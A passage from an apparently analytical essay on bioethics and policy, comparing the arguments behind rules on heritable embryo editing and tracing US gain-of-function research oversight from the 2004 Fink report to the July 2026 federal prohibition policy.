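The table shows what each argument would imply if it were the only reason for the rules.

| | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Laboratory research that destroys edited embryos | Choosing embryos for height or intelligence | Mitochondrial donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Forbid until the risk is low | Allow | Mostly allow | Allow once the evidence is good enough |
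| Embryo status | Forbid if embryos are lost | Forbid | Forbid if embryos are lost | Forbid methods that use up embryos |
| Opposition to enhancement | Allow for disease only | Allow | Forbid | Allow |
| Justice | Allow with fair access | Allow | Forbid, or offer to everyone | Allow with fair access |
| **Actual US rules** | Blocked | Legal in most states with private money | Legal | Blocked |
| **Actual British rules** | A crime | Legal under licence, up to 14 days | Forbidden | Legal under licence |

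The rider may not cover edited sperm and eggs, because its plain wording refers only to embryos. The legal scholar Jacob Sherkow and two colleagues made this argument around 2020, as the University of Illinois' *Congress must clarify limits of gene-editing technologies* explains. Another lawyer could reply that anyone who fertilises an edited egg is intentionally creating an embryo with a heritable modification. If Sherkow is right, the rule leaves out a practice that would put a child at much the same risk but troubles opponents of abortion less, since nobody edits an embryo. That omission fits a concern with embryos better than a concern with safety or descendants. But Sherkow noticed that no legislator in 2019 had considered sperm and eggs, so it may be an oversight. Japan's legislators, who wrote about effects on later generations, expressly included sperm and eggs.

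The second comparison is with embryo selection. Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, two American companies, sell predictions of an embryo's future height and intelligence. No federal law limits the traits that parents may choose, and the FDA does not review such tests before companies sell them. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the best of ten embryos would add only about 2.5 centimetres or 2.5 IQ points on average. Still, the purpose is enhancement, the service is expensive, and parents usually discard or freeze the embryos they reject. If objections based on enhancement, fairness or embryo status were enough to produce a rule in the United States, one would expect a rule against this kind of selection.

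There are other possible explanations for the lack of one. Selection uses genes the parents already have, so it seems less like engineering, and it grew out of IVF, which is popular and lightly regulated. The FDA had a review process for new biological products that Congress could easily block, and embryo selection had no similar process. Britain has a fertility regulator and forbids choosing embryos for such traits. Even so, The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some patients at British clinics had sent their embryos' genetic data to an American company for ranking.

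Mitochondrial donation is the third. In the method used in Newcastle, doctors fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg, then move the parents' nuclear DNA into the donor's egg, which has healthy mitochondria. Parliament approved this in February 2015, by 382 votes to 128 in the Commons, after an ethical review, a public consultation and several scientific reviews. In July 2025 the Newcastle team announced the births of eight children. All were healthy or developing normally, although some had inherited low levels of their mother's faulty mitochondria.

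British ministers had said that mitochondrial donation was not genetic modification, because it left the DNA in the nucleus unchanged. Critics thought this definition was convenient, and it did let Parliament permit one inherited change while keeping the ban on others. But the distinction has some moral weight, because mitochondrial genes have little effect on the traits that parents might want to design.

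In the United States the rider blocks the same treatment. Opposition to enhancement can't explain this, because the treatment is meant to prevent a grave disease. Safety explains it only in part. In 2016 an Institute of Medicine committee judged that American trials could be ethical if doctors at first implanted only male embryos, since men do not normally pass on their mitochondria. If Congress had been concerned only with safety, it could have let the FDA examine the evidence and refuse permission, but it barred the agency from examining the evidence at all.

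### Which argument does the work?

The safety argument does best on the four tests, though not perfectly. It was made long before the rules, the Japanese law states it, and Aderholt used it to save the rider. American rules match it in three of the table's four columns. The exception is mitochondrial donation, where the rider stops the one agency that could judge the procedure's safety from doing so. The rider might instead exist because a clause in a spending bill was easy to pass and renew.

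Concern for the moral status of embryos explains the politics of the rider better than it explains what the rider allows and forbids. Opponents of abortion have been among its most reliable supporters, and its wording is about embryos. But it lets private laboratories edit and destroy embryos, and forbids using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, which is the only way that embryo could become a child. The Dickey–Wicker rider on research funding fits this argument much better.

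Arguments against enhancement clearly shaped some rules outside the United States. The Oviedo Convention separates medical from other purposes, and Britain allows parents to select against serious disease but not for height. The American rider makes no such distinction. Defending it as a barrier on John Evans's slope is awkward when American parents can already buy a ranking of their embryos by predicted intelligence. Still, Berry's slide gives some basis to the fear behind that defence, which is that permission to cure disease would soon become permission to improve children.

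Justice arguments also appeared early, and the gene therapy organisations repeated them in 2025, but they have had little effect on the rules. Neither the rider nor the Japanese law mentions unequal access. The natural answer to unequal access is a subsidy, as with sickle cell treatment, and Bootstrap Bio already markets enhancement in terms of fairness.

The rules have lasted partly because their supporters don't have to agree on a reason for them. Safety matters most to people in the middle, such as Lowey, who would probably accept inherited editing for a serious disease if it worked reliably. If scientists solve mosaicism and unwanted mutations, Cornyn's objections will remain, but he may have fewer allies. Evans's theory can be tested in Japan, which has to review its safety-based law by July 2032. If editing is reliable by then, the theory predicts that the government will find it hard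 to leave the ban unchanged without giving a new reason for it.

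## Gain-of-function research: how weighing risks ended in a prohibition

Both sides of the dispute over gain-of-function research have argued mostly about how likely an accident or attack is, how many people it could kill and how much the research is worth. Hardly anyone involved thinks that altering a virus is wrong in itself or that preventing pandemics is a bad goal. John Evans would call this a thin debate. In July 2026 the US government banned federal funding for a whole category of experiments and declared that nobody should do them anywhere, though one might expect a thin debate to produce rules about how to proceed.

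### Seven kinds of experiment

In 2001 Australian scientists looking for a way to control wild mice accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. That autumn someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, set up a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink to consider how biologists could avoid helping terrorists.

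The Fink report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), named seven kinds of experiment that experts should review before anyone carried them out, including those that would defeat a vaccine, make a disease spread more easily or let it infect new species. The report proposed giving this job to the RAC and the local biosafety committees, which already reviewed gene splicing. It also called for a national advisory board, and in 2004 the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity.

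The government was much slower to require any review. The board proposed a system in 2007, but officials still had not adopted a general policy in 2011, when two research teams finished the kind of experiment that had worried Fink's committee.

### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, told a conference that his team had produced an H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin, had obtained a similar result. Natural H5N1 rarely spread between people, but it had killed about 60 per cent of patients with confirmed infections. The NIH had helped fund both projects.

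The scientists said their results would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. In December the biosecurity board advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. It had never before asked scientists to withhold results. Thirty-nine influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to such experiments in January 2012 and later extended it to about a year.

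The board changed its mind in March, after reading revised versions of the papers. Its members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. They now knew that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, so it looked less dangerous than they had feared. Officials had also found no practical way to give the missing details only to people who needed them. Michael Osterholm, who voted with the minority, complained that the organisers had chosen speakers who favoured publication.

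By then the board could only discuss whether to publish, because the NIH had already funded the work and the scientists had finished it. No public body had considered beforehand whether they should begin. The board was also mainly concerned with deliberate misuse. Secrecy is a natural remedy for that, but it does not prevent an accident in a laboratory that already has the virus.

On the day the board met, the government issued its first policy on dual-use research. Agencies had to review projects on 15 dangerous agents and toxins if the work might produce any of seven effects, most of which resembled those on Fink's list. A second policy, in 2014, made universities and other institutions responsible for identifying such projects. According to the NIH, it covered all work with the 15 agents at any institution that received federal money for life sciences, whoever paid for the project. Fink's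 committee had argued for compulsory review eight years before the first policy, but the government acted only after a public controversy.

### One pandemic in a thousand years, or in 33 billion

In the summer of 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. A scientist then found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus, and the CDC admitted that one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Nobody fell ill, but the accidents made it harder to argue that good laboratories avoided serious mistakes.

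In October the White House paused funding for new research that might make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the severe diseases SARS and MERS, more dangerous in mammals. The NIH stopped 21 projects and later allowed 10 to resume. The pause was meant to last until officials had assessed the risks and benefits.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Tom Inglesby, a physician who worked on biosecurity, estimated the risk by multiplying three quantities. They published the estimate that December in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*.

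1. **The chance of an infection in the laboratory.** American high-containment laboratories licensed to handle dangerous agents had reported four infections among their staff in roughly 2,000 laboratory-years. That is 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year.
2. **The chance that the infection spreads widely.** One infected worker might pass the virus to nobody, or an outbreak might die out by luck. Simulations suggested a chance of between 5 and 60 per cent that it would not.
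3. **The number of deaths.** A flu pandemic might infect about a third of the world's people. If it were as lethal as confirmed H5N1 infections, it would kill about 1.4 billion, but an altered strain could be far milder.

Multiplying the first two figures gives a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and roughly 1 in 1,000 per year that a laboratory would start a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths for each year a laboratory did this work. The higher figure is a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1.4 billion deaths, and the lower is equivalent to a 1 in 10,000 chance of 20 million. If ten laboratories worked for ten years, the chance of at least one pandemic would be between about 1 and 10 per cent.

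Fouchier replied in the same journal early in 2015 that the general record of American laboratories was a poor guide to the risk at his own. None of the four infections involved a virus. His staff worked behind extra barriers and were vaccinated against H5N1, and anyone who had an accident would receive antiviral drugs and go into isolation. He lowered the estimated risk to account for these precautions and concluded that his laboratory would cause an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. He also thought it wrong to assume that his strain would kill 60 per cent of those infected, because it had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air.

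Fouchier's estimate of the chance of an outbreak is at least three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The argument about how lethal the strain would be explains none of this gap, because lethality affects only the number of deaths. Uncertainty about whether an infection would spread explains very little of it, since Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest figure for that chance was only twelve times their lowest. With their lowest figure, 5 per cent, Fouchier's estimate implies a laboratory infection about once in 1.6 billion years, whereas they expected one every 500 years. Nearly all of the gap therefore depends on how much one assumes the precautions reduce the risk of infection.

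Fouchier was right that a well-run influenza laboratory could be safer than average. But four measures that each cut the risk to a tenth will together cut it to one ten-thousandth only if they fail independently. A worker who does not notice an accident, or hides it, for example, will get neither the drugs nor the isolation. The American figures also did not cover a 2004 case in which two researchers at a Beijing institute caught SARS at work and the infection spread to seven other people, one of whom died.

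Toby Ord's warning about very small probabilities applies here too. If there is one chance in a thousand that Fouchier's reasoning is mistaken and that the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures is right, the risk is about one in 10 million a year, some 3,300 times Fouchier's estimate. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures are also uncertain, because four infections are too few to support a precise rate. But they show that the risk could be large enough to need an outside check, and Fouchier's calculation does not rule that out.

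### What Selgelid proposed

The NIH hired Gryphon Scientific to study the risks and benefits. Its assessment, completed in 2016, cost about $1.1 million and ran to more than 1,000 pages. Gryphon found too little information about human error in laboratories to estimate the absolute chance of a pandemic, so it mostly compared the risks of altered viruses with those of natural ones. It described the benefits without quantifying them. This was probably the honest approach, but it meant that nobody could subtract the risks from the benefits, and someone still had to judge whether a given benefit justified a given danger.

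Michael Selgelid's ethics paper was meant to help the biosecurity board make that judgment. He proposed eight considerations: the importance of the research question, whether the benefits are in proportion to the risks, how far scientists have reduced the risks, whether they can manage the remaining risks, justice, democratic decision-making, the quality of the evidence, and international engagement. A project could do better or worse on each. Selgelid pictured a spectrum from studies scientists might have a duty to do to studies nobody should fund, and he deliberately did not draw a line on it between acceptable and unacceptable research.

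In May 2016 the board advised that only a small part of gain-of-function research was dangerous enough to need extra oversight. Its members also agreed that there were studies scientists should not conduct, because the potential benefits did not justify the potential risks. So the board had accepted the principle of a prohibition ten years before the government adopted one, but it wanted reviewers to judge experiments one at a time.

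The health department turned this advice into a review framework in December 2017 and ended the pause. The framework covered experiments expected to create or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, meaning an altered germ likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make them seriously ill. A department committee had to review such a project before the NIH could fund it. The table compares Selgelid's main considerations with this framework and the 2026 policy.

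| Selgelid's consideration | 2017 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the question | The science must be sound and the pathogen a credible source of a pandemic | Help in developing medical products counts as a benefit |
| Benefits in proportion to risks | Potential benefits must justify the risks | Borderline projects need a risk-benefit assessment |
| Reducing risk | No equally effective safer method may exist | Researchers must change the experiment so that it cannot become dangerous |
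| Managing risk | The laboratory must be able to work safely and respond to accidents | Borderline projects need a safety plan and yearly checks |
| Justice | One of several values for reviewers to consider | Not mentioned |
| Democratic decisions | Experts review projects, mostly in private | Institutions may put local residents on their committees; a national body reports each year |

The 2017 framework overlaps considerably with Selgelid's proposal, but this is not good evidence that he influenced it. The board's working group had published draft criteria in December 2015, while he was still finishing his paper, and both drew on ideas that Lipsitch and others had already put forward. The framework also required a project to meet every criterion, whereas Selgelid wanted a strength in one respect to be able to offset a weakness in another.

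The influence of bioethics is clearer in the last criterion, which required the research to be ethically justifiable. Reviewers were to consider non-maleficence, beneficence, justice, respect for persons, scientific freedom and responsible stewardship. The first four values come almost directly from the Belmont Report and Beauchamp and Childress's textbook, and President Obama's bioethics commission had used the phrase "responsible stewardship" in its report on synthetic biology. Susan Wolf, a professor of law and bioethics, sat on the biosecurity board at the time. It is hard to tell how much these values affected decisions, because the committee reviewed only three projects in its first few years and did not publish its reasons, which Lipsitch and Inglesby criticised in 2019.

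### Covid-19 and the end of case-by-case review

From 2014 the NIH paid EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation in New York, to study bat coronaviruses, and some of the work took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH officials decided that the project did not need to go to the review committee. After Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan, Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky accused Anthony Fauci, the head of the NIH's infectious disease institute, of having funded gain-of-function research there. Fauci denied it. They disagreed partly because Paul used the term broadly and Fauci relied on the government's much narrower definition.

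In October 2021 the NIH told Congress that mice infected with one altered virus in Wuhan had become sicker than mice infected with another, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. It added that the viruses in the project were too different from the Covid virus to have caused the pandemic. The origin of the Covid virus is still disputed, and American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions. In 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group thought the available evidence favoured an animal source, but could not exclude a laboratory accident because China had not shared important data.

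In 2023 Florida banned research likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, and Governor Ron DeSantis signed the ban together with bills against mask and vaccine mandates. Paul repeatedly introduced bills to have an independent agency review risky projects before any federal department funded them, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'*. None of his bills had become law when the president acted.

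Meanwhile, the biosecurity board recommended broader oversight in early 2023, and in May 2024 the Biden administration combined the dual-use rules and the 2017 framework in one policy. The policy created two categories of research, dual-use work and work involving pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and required review of both. The universities' association COGR complained that it "vastly expands" the number of agents and experiments needing review. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

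On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research and to replace the Biden administration's 2024 policy within 120 days (Executive Order 14292). Two days later NIH dropped its instructions for the 2024 policy and stopped accepting applications for such research (NIH, *Implementation Update*). In June it told grant holders to identify existing projects that might be affected (NIH, *Implementation Update*, 2025). It soon suspended dozens of grants. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to NIH's director on behalf of 40 organisations that some of this research had long been recognised as essential to public health.

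The replacement policy was more than ten months late. These are the main steps that led to it.

| Date | Rule | Research covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | Dual-use policies | Seven effects, with 15 agents and toxins | Review and a plan to reduce the risk |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | More dangerous influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | No new funding until officials had assessed the risks |
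| December 2017 | Health department framework | Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Review before funding |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | Many more agents and experiments | Review, due to start in May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Seven outcomes, if they could harm society | Funding stopped or suspended |
| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Seven outcomes, with any biological agent, if they could harm society | No federal funding; outside review of borderline work |

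### What the 2026 policy forbids

The White House approved the new policy on 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later. The United States Government (2026) defines dangerous gain-of-function research by a two-part test. The research must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making the harm a biological agent causes worse
2. weakening immunity or making a vaccine against it less effective
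3. making it resist treatment or prevention, or escape detection
4. making it more stable or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or restoring an agent that is extinct or has been eradicated.

The ban covers an experiment only if it achieves one of the seven outcomes and could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that hospitals cannot cope with or serious losses in agriculture.

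The seven outcomes closely follow the seven effects listed fourteen years earlier in the 2012 dual-use policy. But the new list applies to any biological agent rather than to 15, and it leads to a prohibition rather than a review.

Federal agencies can still fund "potential" dangerous research, meaning work that could produce one of the outcomes, if an outside review finds that it does not fall under the ban. A researcher must first state in writing whether a proposal might fall into this category. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution prepare an assessment of risks and benefits and a plan for keeping the experiment from becoming dangerous. A single national body reviews the assessment and plan and makes a recommendation to the funding agency, normally within 90 days. If funded work later appears to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientists must stop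 at once and report it within 24 hours.

Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's director, wrote that funding agencies would no longer mark their own homework, according to a Chinese translation of *Science*'s report on the policy. This addresses the President's Commission's objection in 1982 that the NIH both funded and regulated gene splicing. But the new "independent third-party review body" is less independent than its name suggests. The funding agencies set it up, its members can include government officials, and the agency that wants to fund a project still makes the decision. Ethics is one of thirteen kinds of expertise that the body must include. University committees need at least five members with knowledge of life sciences, but they do not need an ethicist or a local resident.

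A footnote extends the ban to mirror organisms, which would be microbes built from mirror images of the molecules found in all known life. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that people, animals and plants might have little immune defence against them. Under the footnote, creating one counts as making a biological agent more harmful, which is an awkward fit because there is no existing agent to modify. According to *Science*, some researchers think a ban is premature. The argument for acting early is that a ban now stops hardly any current work, but would disrupt much more once laboratories and companies depended on the technique.

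Purely computational research is mostly exempt, even if scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* points out that the government chose to have officials monitor the use of artificial intelligence in biology rather than restrict it.

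The ban covers only federally funded research. A university that receives federal life sciences funding must also identify any dangerous work funded by private donors and report it each year, but the policy does not forbid that work. A company without federal funds is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, although refusing could hurt its chances of federal funding later. The government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require a new statute.

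Accounts of the timetable differ, partly because the policy sets several deadlines, all counted from 20 July 2026. Agencies had 90 days, until 18 October, to set up the review body. They have 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to research institutions, and 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue guidance suited to their own work. CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, expected the policy to take effect in mid-November. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counted the 120 days from the policy's release instead of its approval.

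The guidance and the names of the review body's members do not appear to be public yet, although the earlier deadlines have passed. In September two biosafety specialists, David Gillum and Rebecca Moritz, were asking scientists to comment on their own proposals for the guidance, according to Pandora Report's *Syria's Chemical Weapons Legacy, US Dual-Use Oversight & WHO Biorisk Education* (2026). NIH announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that suspended projects remain on hold until the guidance and the review body are in place.

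### Objections from both sides

ASM (2026) said that the ban would make the country less able to deal with infectious disease, and that the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research was ambiguous. The policy's wording supports the second complaint. It bans research with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome but allows research that "could potentially" produce one to go ahead after review, and it gives no figure or example to separate them. It also defines the required safety plan as "not a plan on how to allow" either kind of research, which seems to contradict the rule that potentially dangerous work may proceed.

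The penalties make such ambiguity more serious. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose their current grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Institutions must also accept that their compliance affects whether the government pays them, so false statements could expose them to fraud lawsuits. A cautious university may therefore tell its researchers to avoid any work that might break the rules. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* that scientists do experiments because they cannot always predict the results. She thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

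The projects suspended in 2025 give this fear some support. *Science* reported that about half of the 40 were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Others studied the antibodies people make against dangerous viruses, without using the viruses directly. The suspensions came under the executive order, and the new review body may release some of the projects, but the suspensions show how broadly officials can interpret the seven outcomes.

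Allen Segal of ASM told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer buildings and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect and treat disease. Better laboratories would reduce accidents, but they would not stop someone from misusing published results.

Lipsitch, now at Stanford, had campaigned for stricter control for more than a decade, but he had reservations about the policy. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes him as saying that in practice it could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". His criticism is harder to dismiss than that of ASM, whose members depend on the grants at stake. An agency could approve a project by deciding that an outcome was merely possible, or stop it by calling the risk substantial. The policy also drops the requirement that reviewers rule out equally effective, safer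 methods, which was the part of the 2017 framework closest to Lipsitch's own argument.

### Did the risk analysis produce the ban?

The argument from risk passes the first two of the four tests, because scientists had made it for more than twenty years before the ban and the policy states it as the reason. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness agency, describes the forbidden research as posing the highest risks to society "without commensurate benefits".

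The ban's scope fits that argument less well. Like the gene-splicing rules, the ban depends on who pays for the work, a gap the president could not have closed alone. The rule on foreign research is a clearer mismatch, because it forbids federal funding for any life sciences research in a country of concern, even if the experiment is harmless. The United States Government cites economic and national security as well as health, and rivalry with China explains this part of the policy better than pandemic risk does.

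Covid-19 is a strong rival explanation for the prohibition. In Executive Order 14292, Trump blamed the Biden administration for funding research in China and wrote that Covid-19 had revealed the danger of such practices. A few weeks earlier, the White House had replaced the government's Covid information site with a page promoting the theory that the virus came from a laboratory. The order stopped the 2024 policy the day before it was to take effect, so nobody could find out whether broader review would work. The government had not published a new assessment showing smaller benefits or greater risks than the biosecurity board had thought.

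Still, it can be reasonable to change policy after a pandemic. If Covid-19 came from a laboratory, estimates of the risk of escape should rise sharply. Even if it came from an animal, the pandemic showed that governments may fail to stop a new virus once it spreads, which makes any escape more serious. But an animal origin would also make research on natural threats more valuable. The pandemic was therefore a good reason to reassess the risks and benefits, but supporters of the ban treated it as proof that the risks were greater.

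Most likely, the long debate about risk produced the list of outcomes and the justification, and Covid-19 and the quarrel over its origin created the political will. Without the pandemic, the government would probably have continued with case-by-case review, as it did in 2017 and planned to do in 2024. It also helped that a president can change funding rules without a vote in Congress, where Paul's bills had stalled.

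Bioethicists played a small part. A committee led by a geneticist raised the issue in 2004, virologists and security experts fought over the bird flu papers, and an epidemiologist and a physician made the best-known case for a moratorium. Paul then did more than anyone else in Congress to keep attention on the issue. Bioethicists contributed the principles in the 2017 framework and the careful argument in Selgelid's paper, but the new policy leaves out both the list of values and Selgelid's idea of a spectrum. Philosophers who wrote about bystanders may feel vindicated, but officials already knew that a pandemic would harm people outside the laboratory.

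The policy nevertheless gives a foundational answer, that there is research nobody should pursue. According to Nextgov, Bhattacharya has said that some categories are "too risky to pursue". *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026) calls the ban the first explicit prohibition of its kind. The United States Government goes further, saying such research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". Risk analysis alone cannot support the words "in any circumstance", because a deadlier natural virus or a much safer laboratory could change the balance of risks and benefits. A footnote to the definition also says that medical benefits should be weighed against the possible harm, so it is unclear whether the policy would ban an experiment with large enough benefits.

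The debate stayed thin, but officials feared the harm enough to impose a prohibition. By Evans's reasoning, such a ban may not last if the fear or the evidence changes. The White House must review the policy at least every four years, and a future president could replace it as easily as Trump replaced the last one.
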